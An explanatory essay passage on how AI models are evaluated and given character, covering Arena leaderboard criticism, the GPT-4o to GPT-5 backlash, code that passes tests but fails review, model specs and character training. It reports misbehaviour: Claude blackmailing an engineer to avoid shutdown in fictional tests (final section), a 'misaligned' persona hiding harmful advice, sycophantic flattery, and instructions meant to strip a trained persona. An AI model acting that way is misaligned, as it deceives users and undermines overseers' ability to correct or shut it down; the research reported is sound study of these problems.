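Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The chosen model looks 20 points better than the other 26, on average, although all 27 are equally good. New votes gradually reduce this advantage. If the model collects another 1,200 votes after its release and Arena averages them with the earlier ones, about 10 of the 20 points remain.

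Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that such a difference is within the margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a lab that can pick the higher of two scores benefits from the margin of error.

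The two sides disagree more about how much a lab can gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena replied that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to Arena. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which then shrinks towards zero. The calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so LMArena's figure is plausible as the gain from luck alone.

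But versions of a model usually differ in more than luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. Some of that gap is probably real and would remain after new votes. LMArena sees helping companies find their best models as a benefit of private testing. On Arena, though, the best model is the one that wins most votes, and votes depend partly on length, formatting and tone. A lab that tests 27 versions can find the one whose style voters like most, and that version's score will hold up after release.

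Labs can also train their models on Arena data. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on mixtures with different shares of this data, keeping the total amount of training the same. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond. Singh and colleagues chose the test because its results correlate closely with Arena's, but the exact gain with human voters could still be different.

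Both Arena and its critics have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its models on Arena, and they began the study after finding that Arena showed one of those models to voters less often than rival models. Arena earns money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other companies.

Arena has accepted part of the criticism. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets every developer test several versions privately, subject to Arena's capacity. If a developer releases one of these models, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the scored version and the public version are identical, which closes the loophole that Meta used.

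The policy doesn't require Arena to publish the scores of versions that a lab tests and then drops, although Singh and colleagues had recommended this. They also wanted a public limit on the number of private versions, such as three at a time. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for something simpler, a footnote on each top-ranked model giving the number of versions its developer had tried and how they scored. With that number, readers could estimate how much of a score might be due to luck.

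### Is style a bias or a preference?

Surge AI argues that style distorts Arena's ranking because voters choose answers with "the aesthetics of competence" over correct ones. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them, including one for an answer that contained a made-up detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in expert judgement, and the 52% figure reflects one company's standards. But a voter who doesn't check facts can easily prefer a long, confident answer that is wrong. The effect can also spread beyond leaderboards because, as Scale AI notes, reward models tend to favour length and formatting too.

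The opposing view is that presentation is part of an answer's quality. Headings and lists make instructions easier to follow, and many people find a friendly reply more pleasant to read. LMSYS considered it natural for style to affect votes, and said it aimed to separate the effect of style from that of content so that people could see both. Which score is more useful depends on the reader. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use will usually get its default length and formatting, so the unadjusted score may be the better guide. The adjusted score is more useful to a programmer who plans to specify the length and format of every answer.

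Style control can't show whether voters are right to like long answers, because the length coefficient would be the same whether the extra text was useful or only looked thorough. A better test would show randomly chosen users the same content at different lengths and then check what they understood or did with it. In 2024, LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

Some evidence suggests that first impressions differ from what people prefer later. About 70% of the votes in LMArena's 2025 data were the first in a conversation. As conversations went on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often and Google's Gemini models won less often. The Gemini models' win rate fell less when the previous answer had also come from a Gemini model, so part of the decline may have come from continuing another model's work. Willison, who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet every day, was surprised that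 it ranked 20th.

Zuckerberg also cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a great model that wasn't near the top of Arena. He concluded that Meta should be guided mainly by what people say they want from its products and what their behaviour shows they prefer.

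## What do users value that the scores miss?

People's behaviour doesn't always match what they say they want, so a company that follows Zuckerberg's advice still has to choose what to measure. Its options include a vote between two answers, a thumbs up, return visits, success at the task, and the user's judgement on reflection.

Suppose a tenant asks two assistants whether they can end their lease early. One replies warmly and at length that 30 days' notice is enough, and drafts a letter to the landlord. The other replies in two lines that it depends on the lease, and asks to see the clause on ending it. If the tenant saw both answers side by side, they would probably vote for the long one, because it looks complete and they can't see anything wrong with it. They might well give it a thumbs up too.

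But the lease requires 60 days' notice. The landlord rejects the letter and the tenant must pay another month's rent, so the task has failed. The tenant goes back to the assistant four times that week for help with the dispute, which looks like enthusiasm in a count of return visits. A month later, the tenant thinks the two-line answer would have been better. The vote, the thumbs up and the return visits all favour the wrong answer, while the two measures that favour the right one, the task's outcome and the tenant's later opinion, take weeks to collect.

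A vote records a user's first impression of one answer, which length and formatting affect. Few people bother to give a thumbs up. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, studied a coding service whose users rated only about 5% of their sessions, and those who left ratings tended to have sent more messages. Relying on approval can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

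People return to a model because they are satisfied with it, but also out of habit or because they have a task to finish. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), people who started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who came to it from a competitor.

Success at the task is less objective than it sounds, because somebody has to define it, and the definition can leave out things the user cares about, such as staying on good terms with the landlord. The user's judgement on reflection probably comes closest to what they value, though luck can distort it. If the landlord had happened to accept the letter, the tenant would have remembered bad advice as good. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, describes an internal debate about how to favour "long-term value over short-term satisfaction", but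 doesn't say how the company measures either.

### When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. This was a natural experiment, because the model changed overnight for many people while the app stayed the same, without a researcher arranging it. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on the usual coding, mathematics and science tests, so anyone judging by scores would have expected users to welcome it.

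Many users called GPT-4o's successor cold. One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI let paying users go back to GPT-4o, which it retired in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes users who called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors "robotic" and "soulless".

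The most detailed study of the August protest is *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. It covers 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and checked it against ten descriptions, such as grief or disruption to work. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it as a tool. These figures include the 6.3% that did both. Nearly 59% of the posts matched none of the ten descriptions.

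Users were probably right that the model's personality had changed. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) ranked 144 traits by how often a model favoured them over 10,256 rounds. In each round, the model was told to adopt one of two traits without naming it, and a second model guessed its choice from the reply. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th and "enthusiastic" fell 47 places, while "structured" rose from 9th to 1st. "Patient" also rose, from 79th to 17th, so "colder" is only a rough description of the change.

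These rankings show which traits a model picks when it has to pick one, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary conversation. They also leave out GPT-5, the model that caused the protest. They cover the later GPT-5.1, which Simo presented as having a more natural, conversational tone, so the change in August may have been larger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* found that the models' empathy was not what changed. This is compatible with the rankings, because a model can respond to distress with as much empathy as before and still sound less enthusiastic.

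Some users also thought GPT-5 was worse at the tasks they used it for. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, paraphrases a user who had relied on GPT-4o to critique their fiction. According to this user, GPT-4o had noticed symbolism and irony without prompting, whereas GPT-5 invented details and pretended to have read the story. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collects comments in Japanese and English, one person mourns a "friend of my heart" and another complains that the new version contradicts itself. High scores in mathematics don't guarantee good literary criticism, so part of the backlash may have been about skills standard tests didn't cover.

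Another complication in the experiment is that OpenAI changed the model and took away the choice of model at the same time. Lai found the language of rights and consent in 27.7% of posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief showed no such difference. Some of this link is to be expected, since complaining about losing a choice is already close to claiming a right. Still, several users said they objected to the removal itself. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Such users might have accepted GPT-5 calmly if OpenAI had kept GPT-4o available.

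### How representative were the protesters?

Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, an average of almost four posts each. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users when GPT-5.1 came out, by Simo's figure, so the study included about one account for every two million users. The sample also covers one language, one platform and nine days. Lai adds that people write posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

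*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the same movement by theme. Experiences with GPT-4o made up 14.89% of the posts, organising the protest 10.91%, and users' rights and the governance of AI 9.69%. The larger sample gives a fuller picture of what the protesters cared about, but neither study can estimate what share of users preferred the old model. People who preferred GPT-5, didn't notice the change, or disliked GPT-5 and stopped using it would rarely have posted under #keep4o.

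OpenAI could have estimated how many users preferred the older model from the number of paying users who switched back once they had the option, or from a trial that randomly assigned users to one model or the other. The protest does show that a group of users cared enough about a model's manner to reject a successor with better scores, and that OpenAI thought them important enough to reverse its decision. A small group can matter to a company if its members pay and use the product heavily.

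### Code that passes the tests

Attachment to a companion is hard to compare with a test score. Programming allows a more direct comparison, because open-source projects have maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the code. Their decision is a practical measure of whether the change is good.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes written by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and they didn't know which fixes were written by people and which by models.

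The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. Even with this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

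Some of the rejected code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and GPT-5 had more trouble with this than Anthropic's models did. The tests also missed plain errors, and the maintainers rejected other fixes because they broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

METR warns against treating these results as the limit of what the models can do, since each had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the code. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be quite different for models from late 2026.

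Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' standards into a benchmark, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 maintainers spent about 40 hours on each task, writing the criteria they would apply in a review. A solution passes only if it meets every criterion a maintainer would treat as essential.

The second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), puts more weight on requirements that the user doesn't state. Cognition contrasts it with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose instructions list almost everything the model must do, including writing a program that runs at least 5,000 times faster than an existing one. A FrontierCode task might instead report a bug in one part of the code, and the model should notice the same bug in a similar part. Models should also reuse the project's existing code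 where they can, and write tests that would catch real mistakes.

These requirements separate models that previously had similar scores. On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 47.5%. On version 2.0, they scored 45.5% and 26.3%, so the gap grew from 7 points to 19. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

The 49.1% score is a weighted total of the criteria a solution meets, with zero for any solution that fails an essential one, so it isn't the share of the model's work that maintainers would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grading relies on hidden tests and the maintainers' written criteria, so it predicts their judgement, but they don't review each new solution. The standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, Cognition's reference solution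 differs from the change the project accepted, in many cases because reviewers had found subtle faults. Epoch AI labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

FrontierCode is also a benchmark, with a score that labs can publish and compete on. Earlier scores missed some of what users value only because nobody had done the expensive work of writing it down.

### Do benchmark scores predict users' ratings?

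*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of benchmark scores with people's ratings. It covered four sizes of Meta's Llama 2 Chat and 160 benchmarks. In the study, 2,104 paid participants compared each model's answers with those of GPT-3.5, on requests such as how to make minestrone or how to word a complaint about parking more kindly. On most of the benchmarks, models that scored higher also got higher ratings. The main exceptions were ratings for safety and for resisting attempts to draw out harmful or dishonest answers, which tended to fall as benchmark scores rose.

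This evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The four models differed mainly in size, so any two abilities that improve with size would rise together. And with only four data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 (where 1 is a perfect correlation) to meet the usual standard of statistical significance.

Other studies suggest that scores predict ratings best when the test resembles how people use the model. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), models' results on Estonian exams correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings of their answers to open-ended questions in Estonian. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found correlations above 0.80 between tests in Basque and votes on answers in Basque, particularly for tests written in Basque rather than translated into it. Tests in Spanish had no correlation with those votes on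 average.

Benchmark rankings also tend to match one another more closely than they match voters' rankings. *TRUEBench* (2025) tests models as assistants for everyday work. Its ranking correlated at over 0.9 with that of GPQA Diamond, a set of specialist science questions, but at 0.74 with that of Chatbot Arena, which is based on users' votes.

Accuracy can also change when a person works with the model. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), 650 people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and earned ten cents for each correct answer. When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o's accuracy was on average 25 percentage points higher than Llama's. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used the models, and to 5 when they first tried to answer on their own.

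The gap narrowed because people often left out part of the question, which reduced GPT-4o's advantage, and because they caught some of Llama's mistakes. Across individual questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy on its own and its accuracy with a user was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues would have expected at least 0.88 if the two settings had measured the same thing. Both models are now old, but people still leave out parts of their questions.

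The study of the coding service offers the closest look at users doing their own work. It had 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. In a series of A/B tests, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each new conversation to a version of the service and invited users to rate its work from one to five stars. They then estimated the average rating for each version, using a model that predicted the ratings people hadn't given:

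estimate = average of the real ratings + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

λ controls how much the predictions count. The subtraction cancels any consistent error in them if rated and unrated sessions are otherwise alike. That assumption is substantial, because 95% of sessions have no rating and the rated ones contain more messages.

When Claude Sonnet 4 replaced the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, satisfaction rose by 5.86%, and Sonnet 4 also did better on most of the seven relevant benchmarks. But when GPT-5 replaced Sonnet 4, satisfaction fell by 7.83%, even though GPT-5 did better on six of the seven. The differences varied greatly with the task:

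| Task | GPT-5's lead in users' ratings | GPT-5's lead on a similar benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing automated checks | +24.05% | +28.87% |
| Fixing reported problems | +7.54% | +1.80% |
| Writing tests | +4.01% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.62% | −0.75% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.07% | +15.81% |
| Research | −7.84% | +14.62% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

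Chen and colleagues report a correlation of −0.18 between these two sets of differences, and describe the models' ratings and scores as "anti-correlated". The figures in the table give a correlation of about +0.30. There are only seven tasks, some with few ratings, so neither value is reliably different from zero. The overall fall in satisfaction is firmer evidence because it comes from random assignment. It shows that a model can do better on most of the relevant tests and still satisfy its users less.

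It is harder to say why they were less pleased. Users sent 32% fewer messages in sessions with GPT-5, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people gave up. Yet when the researchers read 20 low-rated sessions, they found frustrated users sending more messages as they tried to recover from repeated errors. So a low message count can mean that someone gave up or that the work went smoothly. Users also sent 16% fewer code changes to their projects with GPT-5, which fits the idea that they gave up.

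### Different people and different tasks

The reasons people give in surveys for choosing an assistant are less dramatic than the protest over GPT-4o. Awan and colleagues collected 388 responses in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek got similar satisfaction ratings, but only a few dozen people rated Claude or DeepSeek, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Users were drawn to ChatGPT by its interface, to Claude by the quality of its answers, to DeepSeek by recommendations, and to xAI's Grok by its looser content policy.

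The two most common frustrations were false statements and content filters. These users were mostly developers, students and other heavy users of AI. A survey of people who use chatbots for companionship might have produced more complaints about tone.

Of the 170 people who gave full details, 82.4% used at least two assistants, and more than half used three or more. This could be because people choose different assistants for different jobs, though some may just have been trying them out.

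A single person's preferences can also change with the subject. According to Simo, OpenAI's user research found that some people want direct, neutral answers and others want empathy and conversation, but that most want both at different times. They might want more empathy when asking about their health or a relationship, and more directness when looking up a fact or requesting advertising copy. Simo gives no figures for the size of each group. If this description is right, OpenAI couldn't work out how warm the next answer should be from average satisfaction, even if it measured that perfectly.

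## How does a lab choose a character and train it into a model?

A developer that wants its model's manner to suit the situation first has to decide which manner suits which. OpenAI and Anthropic write these decisions down in a behaviour specification, which describes how their models should behave. They then have to train a model to behave that way.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, covers far more than style. Each rule has one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Users and developers can't override root rules, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against contributing to a catastrophe. Most rules about style are guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, in the version that OpenAI (2025) published in October, a polite offer of help is the right reply to "Hello", and "Yo! What's up?" with a smiley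 is a violation. The reverse is true if the user opens with "yooooooooo".

Rules about truthfulness rank one level above rules about style. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override them, so a user's chatty tone should make the model chattier without making it less accurate. When warmth and honesty conflict, the model may be polite but may not tell white lies.

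By default, OpenAI wants its models to sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". On length, it weighs the value of thorough explanations and complete, usable work against redundant text, which wastes the user's time and the developer's money. It gives no formula for balancing these and relies on examples. A model asked for the capital of France should name Paris without first describing the country. But if someone asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago, answering only "about 100" violates OpenAI's guidelines, because the user needs the assumptions behind the estimate.

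In some of the examples, the approved and rejected replies differ only slightly. When a user is dreading Monday, the approved reply suggests looking forward to a good coffee or a playlist. A rejected reply, which OpenAI marks as not subtle, suggests "a decadent latte or a silly podcast" and a day of comfortable socks. The advice is nearly the same. It would be hard to write a general rule that separates the two replies, and reasonable people might disagree about which is better.

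OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a December revision of the Model Spec that added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the other December changes as minor edits, so the style rules carried over. Another revision in August 2026 clarified how a model should handle false premises and removed advice meant for older models.

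OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, including its own staff, customers and policymakers. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and dozens of employees have contributed text. The document aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. OpenAI argues that more intelligent models would still need such a document, because intelligence alone can't settle which trade-offs between values are right. Publishing it also helps users tell whether an odd behaviour is a fault or intended.

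### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published the current version of its own specification, Claude's constitution, in January 2026. Lambert contrasts it with Anthropic's earlier lists of principles. The newer document describes the traits and values Anthropic wants Claude to have and explains the reasoning behind the principles. Anthropic staff called the version used for Claude Opus 4.5 the "soul document".

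The two companies also use their documents differently. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning it describes the behaviour but leaves the training method open. One of OpenAI's methods is deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it answers. Anthropic uses its constitution as a source of training material. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude on documents about the constitution and on example answers rewritten to fit it, and then by reinforcement learning.

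Outsiders can check a rule with examples more easily, because they can often tell whether an answer breaks it. Explaining the reasons may be more useful in situations nobody anticipated. The difference is one of degree, because OpenAI also gives reasons for many of its rules.

### When the principles conflict

Any long specification will contain principles that conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for such conflicts in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (October 2025). They paired 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations and generated more than 300,000 queries where satisfying both values in a pair would be difficult. They then gave these queries to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

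In one query, an internet company that serves wealthy cities and poor rural areas asks whether to charge the poorer customers less. Claude Opus 4's answer strongly favoured fairer prices, while the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. A judging model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Disagreement was measured by the standard deviation of the 12 scores, which would be 0 if all the scores were the same and 3 if half were 0 and half were 6.

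At least two models differed meaningfully on more than 220,000 queries. On more than 70,000 of these, the split was much wider, with some models favouring a value that others opposed. Zhang and colleagues designed the queries to cause disagreement, so these numbers don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use.

Models from the same company tended to make similar choices. Claude models more often prioritized ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity. OpenAI's models more often favored efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok more often favored emotional depth and connection. Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others but usually explained why and suggested an alternative. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate of flat refusals. So the models differ in character as well as style, although "emotional depth" might partly describe a warmer tone.

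Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against the public Model Spec. All five broke it on the same query 5 to 13 times more often when the models' answers varied widely. Many of those queries exposed a contradiction. For example, under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions but also restrict dangerous information. If a user asks for risky information that has legitimate research uses, helping could break the safety rule and refusing could break the rule about good intentions.

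A contradiction is one possible explanation for the link between disagreement and violations. Another is that some questions may simply be hard, so models give varied answers and break even a clear rule. Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in pre-training and other stages also contribute. Claude models did most of the judging, the list of values came from Claude's conversations, and three of the five researchers worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. These ties to Anthropic could have biased the comparison between companies, though they matter less for contradictions that anyone can find in the text.

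The ambiguity also showed up when three models judged whether answers complied with the Model Spec. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved an answer that pushed back on the user's request, reasoning that a conscientious employee would do the same. Claude Sonnet 4 marked it as a violation because the user had only asked for a text to be reworked. A lab that trains a model on such judgements gives it inconsistent feedback.

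### Why the choice might matter to society

In *AI character is a big deal*, the research group Forethought argues that these decisions are far more important than the word "product" suggests. It defines character as the stable dispositions that shape how an AI handles ethically significant choices, which include honesty and obedience but not how many emoji it uses. Forethought argues that AI systems will increasingly advise political leaders, run organisations and draft laws, so small differences in their dispositions could matter in rare crises, such as an attempted coup, or in very common requests, such as a question about how to vote.

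In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state wants to seize part of an allied country and asks an AI chief of staff for a plan. A sycophantic AI praises the idea and starts work, while another first raises serious problems with it. Sycophancy could do great damage here, though it is merely irritating when someone shares a poem.

The main objection is that companies and users leave little room for character to make a difference. Competition pushes developers towards whatever customers and governments want. A determined user, such as the head of state, can rephrase the request, retrain the model or order the AI to proceed despite its objections.

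Forethought accepts that this narrows the range of possible characters but thinks labs still have a good deal of choice. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ, and all have customers. People often ask for advice before they know what they want, so an adviser's disposition can affect the decision. Constitutional crises are also too rare for the market to punish a company whose AI would behave badly in one. People's expectations may also depend on the first AIs they use, so if they get used to an AI that objects to unethical requests, they may be shocked by one that doesn't.

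The point about rare situations seems strongest, because it holds even if competition is fierce. The size of the effect is much less certain. Forethought relies on hypothetical cases and historical analogies, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's decision not to report a false missile alert. Nobody has measured how much an AI adviser's character changes a leader's decisions.

### Anthropic's first character training

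Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 in 2024. *Claude's Character* (Anthropic, 2024) explains that the company first had to decide how Claude should handle contested moral and political questions. Anthropic thought that adopting each user's views would be insincere, that training Claude towards the political centre would still impose one set of views, and that having Claude claim to have no views would make it seem more neutral than it was. It chose to train Claude to be honest about whatever leanings it had and curious about other people's views.

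Researchers then wrote a list of traits in the first person. One begins "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". From there, the model did most of the work:

1. Claude generated messages that a person might send and that were relevant to a trait. For the trait about honesty, such a message might come from someone asking whether their first novel is ready for publishers.
2. Claude saw the traits and wrote several responses to each message.
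3. Claude ranked its responses by how well they fitted the traits.
4. Anthropic trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to teach Claude the traits.

This is a variant of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on AI feedback guided by written principles. It needs no human ratings, so a lab can produce a lot of data cheaply. But Claude both writes and judges the answers, so if it treated bluntness as honesty, it could write blunt answers and then rank them highly. Anthropic therefore had researchers check closely how each trait changed the model's behaviour, and described the writing and adjusting of traits as "relatively hands-on".

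Anthropic presented this work as part of making AI safe, and warned that "an excessive desire to be engaging" would be a bad trait. But the procedure works on whatever list of traits a company supplies, so companies could still use it commercially, as Lambert expects. Anthropic didn't report how much the training changed Claude, only that many people found Claude 3 more engaging and that character training might be part of the reason.

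### A version that outsiders can inspect

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave researchers outside the big labs their first way to study this process, by publishing a complete method with its code, data and trained models. Lambert is a co-author, and the sarcastic, poetic and caring Llama models in his lecture come from this work. The team trained three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, to take on each of 11 personas. Some personas mainly concern manner, such as humorous, nonchalant and mathematical. Others concern values, including "flourishing", which puts the good of humanity first, and "misaligned", which hides harmful advice in helpful-sounding answers.

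For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter", and revised the wording after seeing how early versions of the models behaved. Anthropic's 2023 constitution consisted instead of instructions for choosing between two responses.

The first stage of training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, gets the constitution in its system prompt and answers in character. The small model answers without the constitution. The in-character answer is automatically treated as the preferred one, so nobody has to rank the answers.

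The small model learns from these pairs through direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model. In its standard form, the loss for one pair is:

L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely training has made an answer. σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the curve that Arena uses to turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss, which widens the gap between the two answers.

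β controls how much a given change counts, and Maiya and colleagues set it to 0.1. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 10 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 10, the bracket is 20, multiplying by β gives 2, and the loss falls to 0.13. Over an answer of 200 tokens, a rise of 10 makes each token only about 5% more likely on average.

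This loss depends only on the gap, so a model could lower it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one fell further. Maiya and colleagues added a small term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. To keep training stable, another term penalises large changes in the model's token-by-token predictions.

DPO doesn't separate differences in character from other differences between the answers. GLM 4.5 Air's answers may also show more knowledge than the small model's, or differ in phrasing and length, and the training rewards those differences too.

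In the second stage, the newly trained model writes about itself. It answers ten prompts 1,000 times each, including one that asks for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. The nonchalant version of Llama explained that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles it lived by. The model also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, each ten turns long. In one, two sarcastic models discussed watching paint dry in great detail. The researchers then fine-tune the model on all 12,000 texts. The writing is meant to fill in details of the character that the ten statements leave out, and the training is meant to make those details part of the model's usual behaviour.

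### Did the character change?

Asking a model to describe its personality is a poor test because its descriptions match people's impressions only weakly. Maiya and colleagues instead had a judging model guess which of two traits a model had adopted. After 25,000 rounds with about 150 traits, they calculated a chess-style rating for each. Krishna and colleagues later applied the same kind of test to GPT-4o and its successors.

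Before training, Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama colloquial, and Gemma enthusiastic and even anxious. Training with the "loving" constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The ratings also spread out, which means the models had stronger preferences. Traits opposed to the constitution became less common, although the constitutions described only the desired behaviour. "Flourishing" and "loving" both reduced arrogance, but "flourishing" made the models focus more on ethics, while "loving" made their manner gentler.

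The test can distinguish between similar characters, and it shows that training changed the models a great deal. It is weaker evidence that the models acquired exactly the intended character. All three learned from the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, so they may have converged partly on its portrayal of a loving assistant. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend repeating the tests with human raters and other judges.

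The researchers next tried to make the models drop their characters. They added one of eight instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to its "real identity". They then tested whether a separate classifier could identify the persona from the answer. Models given a character through a system prompt often went back to sounding like generic assistants. Steering, which pushes a model's internal activations towards a trait, worked well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen. Character training was the most reliable method on average.

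In another test, the original model wrote the first answer in its usual bland style. The trained model, which could see that answer, then responded to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of each persona's cases it finds with the share of its guesses that are right, measures how recognisable the characters remained. After only the first stage of training, the score was 0.79 for Llama, 0.66 for Qwen and 0.84 for Gemma. Adding the second stage, which trained the models on self-description, raised it to 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95, though it isn't clear whether the content of the self-descriptions mattered or just the extra training in character.

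Finally, GLM 4.5 Air compared pairs of answers for coherence. The table shows how often it preferred the fully trained model to each alternative:

| Alternative | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| First training stage only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

Gemma's 56.5% is close to a tie, given the standard error of 6.2 points. Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma exaggerated less than the others when prompted to play a character. So for some models, a good system prompt may produce a character nearly as coherent as training does. Scores on five standard ability tests mostly changed little, except with the "misaligned" persona.

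A product doesn't always need a character that resists removal. Under the Model Spec, a user's tone or request should be enough to change the assistant's style. The tests show that the trained models resist instructions to stop acting, but not whether a user who wants a serious answer could get one from the humorous model. A lab would want a model to adapt its manner easily while keeping its values, but a single training process may make both hard to change.

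### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Anthropic's more recent work also trains models on texts about their own character. Kutasov and colleagues wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

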